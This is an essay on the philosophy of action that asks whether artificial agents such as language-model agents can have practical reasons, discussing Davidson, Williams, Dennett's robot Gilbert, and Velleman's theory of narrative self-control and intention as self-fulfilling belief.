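# Can artificial agents have practical reasons for action?

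## What a reason for action is, and what is asked of a machine

A reason for action, or practical reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. If it is raining, that is a reason to take an umbrella, and if a friend is ill, that is a reason to visit her. People weigh such considerations when they decide what to do, cite them to explain their actions, and criticise one another for ignoring them. Plato and Aristotle wrote about how reason guides conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), discussion over the past sixty years has shifted from reason as a faculty of the mind to the particular reasons that guide or justify what people do.

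Most of that discussion concerns human beings. The philosopher J. David Velleman extended it to machines. He claimed that a robot decides for reasons if it tells a story about itself and acts partly to make that story true.

Language models have since made the question practical. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own it only writes text. A language-model agent is a language model that a surrounding program connects to tools and memory. The program carries out any commands the model writes, such as a web search, a change to a file or a purchase, and returns the result to the model as new text, repeating this until the task is complete. Such an agent often writes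 a plan, for instance to compare the trains, book the cheapest and send the ticket to the customer, and then carries it out. A person who did the same would have reasons for doing so. The agent may have reasons too, or it may only behave as if it does.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Anna sees drops on her window and takes an umbrella to work. It is raining, which favours taking the umbrella. A fact that favours an act is a normative reason for it. Normative reasons can compete. The umbrella is heavy, which is a reason to leave it at home, and what Anna ought to do depends on which reason is stronger. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts, and the rain is also Anna's motivating reason.

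Now suppose the drops come from a neighbour watering plants on the balcony above. There is no rain, and nothing favours taking the umbrella. Anna still acts in light of the rain she thinks is falling. The fact that she believes it is raining explains her act, so it is an explanatory reason. So is the fact that she is cautious. She weighs neither fact, because she is thinking about the weather and not about her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same division with Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. Nothing favours the killing, the supposed infidelity motivates it, and his belief in the infidelity explains it.

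A machine's behavior clearly has explanatory reasons. Some fact always explains why a washing machine stopped, and an engineer can call that fact "the reason" without implying that the washing machine had a reason for stopping. The dispute is about whether machines can have normative or motivating reasons.

### Acting for a reason and acting in accordance with one

Someone in a burning house has an excellent reason to leave. If she smells smoke and walks out because of the fire, she acts for that reason. If she does not know about the fire and is going out for milk, the fire is still a reason for her to leave, but she acts only in accordance with that reason, not for it.

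A thermostat falls short for a different reason. It turns on the heating when the room gets cold, so it responds to the fact that favours heating, but a metal strip that bends and closes a switch does not treat the cold as counting in favour of anything. A chess program is harder to classify. When it moves a threatened queen, it has represented the threat, calculated what would follow from many alternatives and scored them, and it makes that move because it scored highest. This looks much more like deliberation, though it is debatable whether scoring a move highly is a way of treating something as counting in its favour.

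The philosopher Warren Quinn described a human counterpart of the thermostat, a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing to be said for doing so. He seems not to act for a reason. Many philosophers conclude that to act for a reason, one must take some consideration to favour the act, a view they call the guise of reasons.

Whether machines can act for reasons depends heavily on how much this "taking" involves. If it means believing that the consideration is a normative reason, then the agent needs the concept of a reason. Critics reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without that concept. Others require only that the consideration seem to favour the act, as a stick in water seems bent. Kieran Setiya drops the requirement because he thinks a theory of acting for reasons must above all explain the special knowledge people have of their own actions,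 and that it can do so without the guise of reasons. Dogs and perhaps chess programs meet a low standard for "taking", but neither meets a high one. Language models, unlike dogs, can at least produce sentences about reasons.

Some philosophers also recognise a stricter sense of acting for a normative reason. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Julia Markovits, a person runs into a burning house to help a trapped child, but only because she hopes for praise and reward. Her motivating reason is that she can help the child. This is a good moral reason, but she does not respond to it as one. Some philosophers think this is because she does not desire the child's own good, and others think it is because she does not know how the fact that she can help bears on what to do. Whether she deserves credit depends on whether she acts for a reason in this stricter sense.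 One can deny that a machine acts for reasons in the stricter sense and still think that it does so in the ordinary sense.

### Davidson's causal account

The best-known account of how reasons connect to acts is Donald Davidson's. In a 1963 paper, quoted in the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, he defined an agent's "primary reason" as a pro-attitude, roughly a desire, towards actions with a certain property, paired with the belief that the action in question has that property. For example, Anna wants to stay dry and believes that taking the umbrella will keep her dry. On this account, an action is behaviour that such a pair causes in the right way.

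Davidson was arguing against a widely accepted doctrine that reasons could not be causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that his case rests on people having many reasons for what they do but acting on only one. Someone may vacuum the house early knowing both that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Suppose she acts only because she will have no time later. Her beliefs about what favours vacuuming can't explain the difference between the two reasons, since she thinks both favour it. On Davidson's view, the difference is that only the first reason caused her to act.

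Most philosophers now reject the view that reasons for action are states of mind. Jonathan Dancy objected that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that the reason to take an umbrella is the rain, not someone's belief that it is raining. That belief and the desire to stay dry may still explain why the person takes the umbrella.

Davidson's account doesn't mention flesh or consciousness, so a machine whose internal states function as beliefs and desires would seem to qualify. The difficulty is the requirement that these states cause the action "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the outcome they gave him a reason to bring about, but he did not let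 go intentionally. According to Brewer, it was causally irrelevant that these attitudes gave the climber a reason to let go, because they loosened his grip only by upsetting him.

The same case can arise for a machine. An agent's memory holds the goal of freeing space on a server and a note that ending a certain process would free it. The two entries happen to overload the program, and the process crashes. The goal and the note are grounds for ending the process, and they caused it to end, but nobody would say that the agent ended it for a reason.

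Davidson did not find a way to specify the right kind of causation. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he recalls that he hoped in his first paper that sufficient conditions for intentional action could be stated, but contradicted this hope in a later one. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's pessimism. If they are right, we cannot prove that a machine acts for reasons by checking a list of causal links. Causal evidence can still count strongly against the claim that a machine acted for a particular reason, because a machine did not act on a consideration that made no difference to what it did.

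### Internal and external reasons

In Davidson's account, desire is part of what moves people to act. Bernard Williams made it a condition of having a reason at all. *Internal and external reasons* (Williams 1981) distinguishes two ways of understanding the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the statement is false unless the act would serve some motive the person has. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever the person's motives are.

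Williams called the whole of a person's motives his "subjective motivational set", or *S*. It includes dispositions to evaluate things, patterns of emotion, loyalties and projects, as well as desires. Deliberation can add motives to the set or remove them. Not every desire in the set gives him a reason to act. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. If he does, he still acts rationally relative to his false belief.

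Williams illustrated the external interpretation with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his own motives would never lead him to enlist. Williams argued that the family's claim, taken externally, is very probably false. If something is a reason, someone could act on it, and it would then help explain the action. Only what motivates a person can explain his intentional acts, so the external claim requires that Owen could become motivated to enlist by deliberating correctly. But deliberation starts from the motives one already has. Owen therefore had an internal reason all along if his motives could lead him to enlist, and otherwise he has no starting point for the deliberation that the external claim requires.

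Externalists deny that reasons depend on motives. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, held that all reasons are external. In his example, a man fails to notice that a canal is frozen, and so has a reason not to jump that cannot motivate him. This does not by itself refute Williams, who also allowed reasons that rest on unknown facts. Christine Korsgaard replies to Williams more directly. As Velleman (1996) reconstructs her argument in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, a consideration that does not motivate someone may fail to be a reason for him, or he may be irrational in his response to it. Williams assumes the former, and he is entitled to do so only if nobody can show independently that the consideration is a reason. Velleman accepts the criticism but adds that the externalist still has to show this. He thinks one does not have to choose between the two positions.

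An internalist who wants to know whether a machine has reasons must find out whether it has motives. Williams counts many things as motives, including projects, so a goal that guides a system's actions over many steps might qualify. But the goal might belong only to the person who typed it in. An externalist doesn't need to find a motive, but must then explain what distinguishes a machine that has reasons from a calculator.

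### Having a reason and being able to act for it

Williams's argument began from the idea that you have a reason to do something only if you can do it for that reason. Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, calls this the Practicality Thesis. The rationale is that a reason is supposed to favour *your* actually doing the thing, so you must be able to do it in light of that reason. Many externalists also accept the thesis. Williams is an internalist because he adds the premise that people can be motivated only by what connects with motives they already have.

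Some cases are awkward for the thesis. Nate loves surprise parties but hates them when the surprise fails. A party is waiting for him in the living room, which seems to be a reason for him to go in, but he cannot act on it because learning of the party would spoil the surprise. Archie is so insensitive that he will upset the mourners at a funeral. That is a reason for him to stay away, but his insensitivity prevents him from appreciating it. Defenders of the thesis reply, among other things, that the party makes it good for Nate to go in, and gives his friends a reason to send him there, without being a reason *for Nate*.

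The thesis implies that a simple machine such as a thermostat has no reasons, because it cannot act for any. The cold is a reason only for the people in the room. The cases of Nate and Archie do not change this result, because each of them can act for countless reasons and is unable to act for only one. Under the thesis, something can be a reason for a more complex machine only if the machine can act in light of it.

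### Three questions about a machine

Asking whether an artificial agent can have practical reasons therefore means asking several things:

- Can considerations favour an act by the machine itself, and not just by its owner?
- Can the machine act in the light of those considerations?
- Can one criticise it as irrational when it does not?

Suppose an agent that books trains finds that the evening service is cancelled. The cancellation favours an earlier booking from the traveller's point of view. It is much less clear that it favours anything from the agent's point of view, and some critics hold that it cannot, because nothing matters to a machine. Now suppose the agent writes "the evening train is cancelled, so I will book the afternoon one" and books it. The agent acted in light of the cancellation only if the cancellation led to the booking because the agent treated it as favouring the earlier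 train. If the agent would have booked the afternoon train anyway, the cancellation was not its reason for doing so, despite what it wrote.

Finally, suppose that it writes the same sentence but books the evening train. The owner will call it faulty, as she would a stuck thermostat. Calling it irrational means that it fell short of a standard that applies to it as an agent, which is what Korsgaard would say of a person who is unmoved by a good reason. We can make this criticism without first showing that the machine has normative reasons. The man with the petrol had no reason to drink it, but he wanted gin and believed that the glass held gin, so we could still have criticized him if he had poured it away to get some gin.

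## The robot Gilbert, who acts on what he says he will do

A machine's written account of its own conduct bears on its reasons only if the account affects the conduct. The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, imagined a robot whose story about itself merely follows what it does. Velleman (2005), in *The Self as Narrator*, changed the robot so that it also does what it says in its story it will do, and argued that this robot decides for reasons.

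### Dennett's novel-writing machine

Dennett compared the human self to a centre of gravity. A centre of gravity has no mass or colour, and nobody will find one by taking a chair apart, but it helps explain why a lamp with a heavy base doesn't tip over. Similarly, on his view, we interpret a person's behaviour more easily if we posit a single self behind it, but anyone who looks for that self in the brain makes a category mistake.

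Dennett imagines a computer that writes novels to answer the obvious objection that fictions need real authors. Herman Melville, a real person, invented Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*. Dennett's computer one day prints "Call me Gilbert" and goes on to print Gilbert's autobiography. He stipulates that the computer is not conscious and does not think. Its engineers did not design Gilbert, so a process with no self in it has produced a fictional self.

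Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a television camera. It moves around, and the story it prints now matches what happens to it. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit in the story by someone who looks like you. When somebody locks the robot in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and after its release it sends a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". Dennett thinks we can still maintain that there is no self in the robot. Its computer doesn't know what it is doing, or even that it is creating a character, and he says the same is true of a human brain.

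### The termite colony

Dennett argues that a brain can run a whole life with nothing in charge of it. This is hard to believe, and his best-known reply to that doubt is the example of a termite colony. A colony builds elaborate mounds, explores its territory, organises foraging expeditions and raids other colonies. Dennett (1989) recounts in *The Origins of Selves* that this impressed some hard-headed observers so much that they credited the colony with a "group soul". In fact each termite goes about its own business, influenced by its neighbours, and none has a plan for the colony. The other termites protect the queen, but she doesn't lead them.

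A termite colony's behaviour is purposeful and well integrated even though the colony has no central controller, so such behaviour in a human being does not prove that the brain has one. Dennett (2013), in *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, takes the comparison further, calling each neuron dumber than a termite and semi-independent of the rest.

This removes one argument for a controller, but showing that brains lack one would take evidence about brains. Dennett finds some in Michael Gazzaniga's research on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Such a patient reaches into a closed bag with the left hand and feels a pencil. The sensation goes to the right half of the brain, but the left half usually controls speech, so the patient cannot name the object. Some patients then press the pencil's point hard into the palm.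 Pain signals reach both halves, which gives the left half a clue. The patient starts guessing aloud, and the right half produces a smile when a guess is close. Soon the patient says it is a pencil, and an onlooker sees one person who worked it out. Gazzaniga suspects that ordinary people's unity also comes from partly separate systems cooperating in this way. Dennett accepts this, although it is an extrapolation from surgically divided brains.

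### Velleman's amendment

Velleman grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine with no central authority could write a passable novel. Gilbert's autobiography presents him both as conscious and as a unified agent who controls what he does. Velleman sets consciousness aside and asks only whether the robot could live up to the claim about control.

Velleman amends Dennett's example of a robot that makes its story fit its life. He thinks a robot clever enough to thank people for letting it out of a closet would also be clever enough to say beforehand "I'm going into the closet" and ask them not to lock the door. It would then go in as announced, because if it went somewhere else and got stuck, people would look for it in the closet. This robot can therefore keep its story and its life in agreement either by updating the story after something happens or by saying what it will do and then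 doing it. Velleman names the robot Gilbert and calls it "he".

If Gilbert goes into the closet partly because he said he would, an accurate story should mention that, since stories include causes. Gilbert might begin a thank-you note, for example, by explaining that he is writing because someone let him out. He can likewise say "I'm hereby heading for the closet", which presents the remark itself as one cause of the trip. People often make such remarks. Someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home" to get herself moving. Someone whose hand is hovering over a candy dish says "No, I won't", and the remark may stop him.

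Velleman assigns this work to a part of the robot that he calls the narrative module, which has to keep the story both true to events and coherent. Suppose Gilbert is stuck in the closet, and a subroutine (a part of his program with one particular job) labelled "fear" begins searching for ways to escape danger. The module then adds to the story that Gilbert is getting frightened. "I'm breaking down the door" fits that story much better than a line about backing up his hard disk. The module therefore favours that line, adding to the push from the fear subroutine, and Gilbert breaks down the door. He acts frightened partly because the subroutine is running and partly because his story describes him as frightened.

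### How an announcement tips a contest

In Velleman's main example, Gilbert is rolling down a hall while several subroutines compete for control of his wheels. Fetch New Batteries bids for a trip to the supply closet, while Departmental Service bids for a trip to the library to get a book that a faculty member has asked for. The narrative module keeps a record of both. It is too weak to send Gilbert anywhere by itself, but when it announces a destination, his disposition to bear out his story strengthens the bid for going there.

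Velleman gives no numbers, so the ones below are a constructed example. Let each destination have a bid, and let an announcement add *n* to the bid for the destination it names. An announcement of destination *i* comes true if

bid(*i*) + *n* > bid(*j*) for every other destination *j*.

With *n* = 2, two contests turn out as follows.

| Bids | Gilbert announces the closet | Gilbert announces the library |
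|---|---|---|
| Closet 5, library 4 | 7 against 4: he goes to the closet | 6 against 5: he goes to the library |
| Closet 9, library 4 | 11 against 4: he goes to the closet | 6 against 9: he goes to the closet anyway |

In the close contest, whichever announcement Gilbert makes will come true. He would go to the closet if he announced nothing, so announcing the library changes where he goes, while announcing the closet does not. Velleman calls Gilbert's future epistemically open in such a case, meaning that the facts do not yet determine which announcement is true.

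In the lopsided contest, only the closet announcement comes true. Velleman recognises this limit and says that the module can decide only when the competition is "not too lopsided". He describes two human counterparts. A person may say "I'm leaving" and stay in her chair, which he counts as weakness of will. Or her motives for going may be so strong that she will go whatever she says, and then "I'm leaving" is the only true thing for her to say. Even then, her announcement may determine whether she goes home, goes out for a drink or takes a walk. For example, if staying has a bid of 1 and the three ways of leaving have bids of 6, 5.5 and 5, an announcement that adds 2 to a bid can select any of the three but cannot make her stay.

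More generally, a destination is open to Gilbert if its bid is less than *n* below the highest. Setting *n* at zero gives Dennett's robot, which can truthfully announce only where it was going anyway. If *n* is very large, Gilbert could neglect an urgent need. With bids of 9 and 4 and *n* = 6, for example, he could go to the library because he said he would, even with his batteries almost flat. Velleman thinks a disposition to act in line with one's story is unlikely to override a routine for obtaining essential resources, and a sensible designer would make sure that it didn't.

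### From the mechanism to deciding for reasons

Velleman claims that Gilbert's narrative module can "literally" decide where he goes, and that in effect it decides for reasons. His argument can be laid out like this:

1. Gilbert does some things partly because his story says he will do them.
2. When the bids are close, any of several announcements would come true.
3. In those cases, the narrative module settles what Gilbert does.
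4. It settles this by choosing the announcement that continues the story most coherently, given his circumstances and inner states.
5. In choosing this way, it weighs those circumstances and states as considerations in light of which one act or another would make sense.
6. A system that acts on the result of such weighing decides for reasons.
7. Therefore Gilbert decides for reasons when the bids are close.

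Premise 1 describes a design that an engineer could choose. Velleman also argues that Dennett is already committed to this kind of feedback in human beings. His evidence is multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder, in which a patient seems to have several selves that take turns. Humphrey and Dennett (1989), in *Speaking for our selves*, explain the turns by supposing that different subsystems take control of the brain's language-producing systems, so that the speech seems to come from different people. But patients reportedly change their posture, handwriting and projects as well. Velleman asks why one subsystem doesn't control the mouth while another controls the feet, and answers that patients act out the story they are telling.

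Another answer is possible. Dennett suggests that each personality's emotional style might correspond to a brain-wide change in chemistry, which could alter speech and gait together without either influencing the other. So Dennett can explain the disorder without accepting the feedback. The argument about Gilbert still holds, because it requires only that someone could build such a robot.

Premise 2 follows by simple arithmetic once announcements add something to bids. A programmer could arrange this in a few lines of code, so the premise can't lend the argument much support. A random number generator that added 2 to one of the bids would also leave both destinations open, and nobody would say that it decided anything for a reason.

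The narrative module can settle what Gilbert does, as premise 3 claims, even though it supplies only 2 of the 6 points that send him to the library in the close contest, and Departmental Service supplies the other 4. A committee chair who breaks a tie also settles the question, though most of the votes on the winning side are other people's. It matters more what produces the announcement. Velleman mentions that another subroutine might get Gilbert's speech-producing module to emit "I'm on my way to the library" and so change his course. If Departmental Service did that whenever it was losing, it would be controlling the wheels by a second route, and the narrative module would decide nothing. The module therefore has to choose the announcement on some basis of its own.

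According to premise 4, that basis is coherence. Often one continuation already makes more sense than the others. If none does, the module adds detail. It can record which demand is stronger, or describe more of the surroundings, which may arouse further internal states for it to record. Velleman says one continuation will eventually fit better, but nothing guarantees that this will happen before the robot's batteries run out. A designer could add a time limit and a random choice, but then the robot would not be choosing for a reason.

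Coherence can't just mean doing what one has reason to do, or the account would be circular. Velleman offers one independent basis for it. Some subroutine will cause whatever Gilbert does, so he can look for the act that would have the most satisfying causal explanation, given the subroutines competing for control. But if the strongest bid always supplied the best explanation, the module would always announce the act with the strongest bid. With bids of 5 and 4, it would announce the closet, and Gilbert would go where he would have gone if he had said nothing.

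The module makes a difference of its own only if the story contains something besides the current bids. Ward (2019), in *Moving Stories*, gives a human example. He told himself in the morning that he was turning over a new leaf, with more running and less time in the pub. In the evening he is undecided, and what he said that morning counts against the pub because going there would not fit with it. Gilbert's story could likewise include a promise, such as to deliver the book by noon. Going to the library may then be the more coherent continuation even though its bid is lower.

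Velleman's wider theory requires a general drive to act reasonably, and Ward doubts that anyone knows how to build one. Engineers could plausibly supply competing motives, and even preferences about which motive should win, but he thinks telling them to add a drive to act reasonably is little better than telling them to add an immaterial soul. This objection applies to only part of Gilbert. It is easy to make a robot's announcements influence its behaviour, but when Ward wrote, it was much harder to make a robot judge which continuation of a story makes the most sense. Language models now score possible continuations of a text, so some of that ability exists, although the most likely next sentence is not always the one that makes the best sense of an act.

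The argument depends most on premise 5. Low batteries raise the bid for the closet, much as cold closes the switch in a thermostat. But they also enter Gilbert's story as part of an explanation, that he is heading for the closet because his batteries are low. Velleman calls such an explanation a rationale, an account that would make the action intelligible. Gilbert has the rationale before he moves, and he moves partly because it is a good one. A thermostat has no rationale. A chess program ranks its moves, but it doesn't select a move because of how well it could explain making it.

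Still, a fact can make an act intelligible without favouring it, as Anna's caution does when she takes her umbrella. Gilbert's fear may work the same way. Breaking down the door makes sense for a frightened robot, even if someone is already coming with the key. Velleman can reply that the module takes account of outer circumstances as well as inner states, so if Gilbert knows about the key, it belongs in the story and may make waiting the more coherent continuation. This helps with the example but doesn't remove the general worry. Velleman holds that people treat their desires and beliefs as reasons because those best explain their actions. Someone who thinks that favouring an act differs from explaining it will accept that Gilbert has a rationale and still deny that he treats anything as a reason.

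Premise 6 depends on what deciding for reasons requires. Some people think that only a conscious being can take a consideration to favour an act. Velleman doesn't answer them, since he left consciousness out from the start. He also supposes that Gilbert "understands his own inner workings", whereas Dennett had stipulated that his robot's computer doesn't know what it is doing. To run the mechanism, Gilbert needs a list of active subroutines, their bids and the actions they tend to cause. Whether keeping and using such a list counts as understanding is very close to the original question, so a sceptic can reasonably ask for an argument that it does.

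### What Dennett and his defenders can answer

Dennett could accept the feedback and deny that it puts anything in charge. He describes something similar when he compares a person to a country with a head of state, who speaks for the nation but may have no executive power. By standing for certain values, the head of state encourages the population to express them, and this confirms him in his role. Dennett and Humphrey suggest that a person develops a similar figurehead, a "Head of Mind". On this view, the narrative module is an influential spokesman. But in a close contest, Gilbert's module can make him take either of two actions simply by announcing that he will, which is more power than a figurehead has.

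The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, uses the example of a ship to explain a separate difficulty with the termite comparison. The crew takes readings and turns them into a position on a map. A computer compares the position with the destination and issues an order, such as to head due north, which the crew carries out. The crew members could be automatons who have no idea where the ship is and know as little about the voyage as a termite knows about its colony's affairs. But the ship steers by a single representation of where it is and where it is going, which a termite colony lacks. Ismael concludes that information and control come together in the map itself, with no need for a little captain inside.

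According to Ismael, Dennett's model falls awkwardly between the colony and the ship. It includes a running self-description in which deliberation seems to take place, but the description has no effect on what the body does. She also finds passages where he treats self-description as affecting what people do. In *Consciousness Explained*, for example, he says that people stiffen their resolve for unpleasant projects by reminding themselves of the expected benefits. So the termite colony shows that a system can look controlled when it isn't, but one has to examine a particular system to find out whether it is more like the colony or the ship. The amended Gilbert is like the ship. His subroutines run separately, but the module combines information about them into one story, and that story affects where he goes.

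A defender might add that the narrative module must itself consist of many simple parts, none of which is an author. It surely must, but this doesn't damage Velleman's argument, because he identifies the module by what it does. A better reply is that the module may control only some of what Gilbert does. The abstract of Dennett's *The Self as a Responding—and Responsible—Artifact* (2003) describes competing processes that yield "an only partially coherent agency". Velleman's limit on lopsided contests implies something similar. If one bid is usually far ahead, Gilbert's story will mostly report what he was going to do anyway, and he will decide only now and then. Velleman also thinks people tell many small, disconnected stories, about a meal or a phone call, rather than one story that unifies a whole life. The unity he attributes to an agent is that of governing oneself, not of remaining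 the same person over the years.

In *Artifactual selves* (2016), Dennett also clarifies what he meant by calling the self a fiction. He compares the self to the Equator, which is an abstraction and not an illusion. A chart marked with the Equator can guide a ship, though the Equator itself exerts no force. A defender can likewise say that text about Gilbert steers the robot while Gilbert the character does nothing. Velleman agrees that the representation steers the robot, but he thinks the story about Gilbert is true of the robot, because the robot makes up its next move and then carries it out, as Gilbert does in the story.

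## Deciding as a belief that makes itself true

When Gilbert announces that he is heading for the library, and goes there partly because he said so, his announcement is a prediction that helps make itself true. Velleman thinks human decisions are beliefs of this kind. In the book *Practical Reflection* and the paper "Epistemic Freedom", both from 1989, he argued that intending to do something is believing that one will do it, where the belief helps cause the act and one holds the belief because it will have that effect. If Velleman is right, Gilbert's announcements express decisions in the same sense as a person's do.

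Many philosophers resist this because beliefs and intentions seem to go wrong in opposite ways. If Anna believes it will rain and it stays dry, her belief was mistaken, but if she intends to go for a walk and stays at home, the mistake seems to be in what she did.

### Knowing what one is doing without looking

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that agents know what they are intentionally doing without observation, while everyone else has to look. Someone painting a ceiling, for example, can say what she is doing without watching her arm. Anscombe held that agents also know in this way what they are going to do. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction based on how the speaker feels, whereas "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, and the speaker does not infer from evidence that she will take one.

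Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his record. If the man's own list has "butter" on it, his mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing the list. Anscombe described the knowledge agents have of their own acts with a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands".

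Velleman's theory explains how such knowledge is possible. Anna doesn't need to observe whether she is going for a walk, because her belief that she is going comes before the walk and helps to produce it. Anscombe would not have accepted this explanation, since she did not think of an intention as a mental state that sets the body moving. Holton points out in *Free Will XV*, a set of lecture notes on Velleman, that the theory also implies that intentions are true or false, because it treats them as beliefs. In this respect an intention differs from the shopping list. If Anna stays at home, her intention was a false belief as well as an unfulfilled plan.

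### The definition

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, Velleman defines an intention as an expectation that helps to make itself true, that the agent holds because she wants it to come true, and that represents itself as having both of these features. If Anna intends to walk, she believes that she will walk, this belief helps to get her walking, she holds it because she wants it to come true, and she believes that all of this is true.

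Each part of the definition excludes some cases that are not decisions. Anna may be sure that she is about to sneeze, but this belief does not make her sneeze. An insomniac may lie awake because he believes that he will not fall asleep. His belief is self-fulfilling, but he does not want it to come true and does not intend to stay awake. A tennis player may want to win, believe for that reason that she will, and win because the belief relaxed her. If she does not know that her confidence had this effect, she expected to win but did not decide to.

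According to Velleman, an expectation can move someone to act because people want to understand what they are doing. Once Anna expects to go for a walk, she would find it puzzling to be sitting on the sofa with a book instead, so she has a motive for going. This adds to any other motives she has for walking, much as Gilbert's announcement adds to one of the bids for his wheels.

### How a decision differs from a forecast

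Suppose Anna can take the five or the seven o'clock train home. Her sister wants to know when to expect her, and remembers that Anna has taken the early train on seven of the last ten Fridays. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Chance of being right if she believes "early" | Chance of being right if she believes "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's sister | 70% | 30% |
| Anna | 95% | 95% |

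The sister's belief has no effect on which train Anna catches. The evidence favours "early", and she should believe what the evidence favours. Anna's belief does have an effect. If she concludes that she will take the early train, she will very probably take it, and the same goes for the late one. She reaches her decision like this:

1. She does not yet believe that she will take either train.
2. She has good evidence for two conditional statements: if she comes to believe that she will take the early train, she will take it, and if she comes to believe that she will take the late train, she will take that.
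3. Something makes the late train attractive, such as dinner with a colleague.
4. She concludes that she will take the late train.
5. Her belief adds to her motives for staying, and she stays.

The conditional statements in step 2 can both be true, even though "I will take the early train" and "I will take the late train" can't. Before step 4, Anna's evidence therefore supports neither train over the other. After step 4, she also has evidence that she believes she will take the late train, which together with step 2 makes it 95% likely that she will. Anna created the evidence for her belief by forming it, whereas her sister already had evidence when she formed hers.

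Before step 4, Anna has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. She could truly say either of two incompatible things, because saying either one would make it true. People normally shouldn't assert what their evidence doesn't support, because it might be false. Anna runs very little risk of that whichever train she names, so she may name either, though not both. Her freedom is limited to acts that she has some motive for and is able to do, so she can't make it true that she will fly home just by saying so.

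This freedom doesn't require that the future be undetermined. If a scientist can tell from the state of Anna's brain that she will choose the late train, he can be right only by predicting "late". Anna would still have been right if she had said "early". Velleman thinks people notice that their evidence doesn't restrict what they may say about their next act, and mistakenly conclude that no cause determines that act. In *The Self as Narrator*, he concludes that Gilbert, whose future is open in the same sense, has as much free will as a human being.

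*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* disputes Velleman's explanation of why people seem to themselves to be free. It argues that accounts based on freedom from the constraint of evidence face significant problems. On the simpler account it prefers, people seem free while they deliberate partly because their evidence leaves open how they will decide. This objection does not show that Anna would have been wrong to name the early train.

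### Intending without expecting to succeed

Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes to make ten legible carbon copies. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, but if all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally. So he seems to have intended to make ten copies without believing that he would.

Velleman answers by separating two things that people call intentions. The copier has the *goal* of making ten copies, and a person can pursue a goal while doubting that he will reach it. Anna has *settled* that she will take the late train, but the copier has not settled that there will be ten copies. He has settled, and believes, that he will press as hard as he can. Velleman's theory concerns only what an agent has settled.

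MIT OpenCourseWare cites two cases from the philosopher Michael Bratman that this answer fits less well. In one, someone intends to clear a fallen tree from his drive while doubting that he is strong enough, which makes him much like the copier. In the other, someone decides to stop at a bookstore on the way home, knowing that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride home without thinking. He has settled what to do but doesn't expect to do it. Velleman could say that the cyclist has settled only on stopping if he remembers, but the cyclist wouldn't describe his decision that way.

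Denying that an intention to act includes a belief that one will act also makes two facts harder to explain. People plan around what they intend to do, so Anna can tell her sister to start cooking at eight, and they regard it as irrational to intend two things that they know cannot both happen. If intention includes this belief, Anna can rely on taking the late train because she believes she will take it, and someone with incompatible intentions has contradictory beliefs. Bratman has to explain the demand for consistency by appealing to the function of plans instead.

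### Believing before there is evidence

Before Anna decides, she has no evidence that she will take the late train. Paul Grice worried that if intending includes believing, and people form the belief because they want it to be true, then intention is a licensed form of wishful thinking. Rae Langton made a similar complaint about Velleman's theory in "Intention as Faith" (2004). On her reading, each decision requires a leap of faith, because the agent must form the belief before she gets evidence for it.

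Velleman replies that the evidence arrives together with the belief, so Anna, unlike wishful thinkers, never holds a belief that her evidence fails to support. The disagreement is therefore about the purpose of the rule against believing without evidence. If the rule is meant to protect people from false beliefs, Anna doesn't need it, but if it is meant to make them reason from evidence to their beliefs, she breaks it every time she decides something.

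The permission may also be too wide. Suppose a patient learns that people with his illness recover if they expect to and stay ill if they don't. Because he wants to recover, he manages to believe that he will. His belief is self-fulfilling, he holds it because he wants it to come true, and he knows all this. But nobody would say that he has decided to recover, since recovering is not something one does. Velleman must therefore restrict his definition to beliefs about one's own *acts*. This is awkward because he hoped to explain what makes something an act. The restriction is less awkward when the definition is applied to a robot, because its builders can list what its motors control.

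### Being wrong about what one intends

Bratman's main objection concerns rationality. Suppose Carla intends to visit Lisbon and knows that she must book a flight to get there. If she doesn't intend to book one, she is irrational. A theory like Velleman's can try to explain this as a defect in her beliefs: she believes that she will go, that she will go only if she books, and that she isn't going to book.

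But people make mistakes about their own intentions. Carla may wrongly think that she decided last week to book the flight tomorrow. She then believes that she will go, that she must book to do so, and that she will book. Her beliefs are consistent, but she lacks an intention that her plan requires. Bratman concludes that the demand to intend the necessary means cannot just be a demand for consistent beliefs.

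A defender of Velleman can say that if Carla expects to book the flight tomorrow, this expectation may well lead her to book it, and then it functions as an intention. That will sometimes be true, but she holds the expectation because of a false memory, not because it will make her book the flight. If she then doesn't book it, she has made a practical mistake that her consistent beliefs concealed. The objection doesn't refute the definition of intention, but it weakens Velleman's claim that the rationality of action reduces to that of belief.

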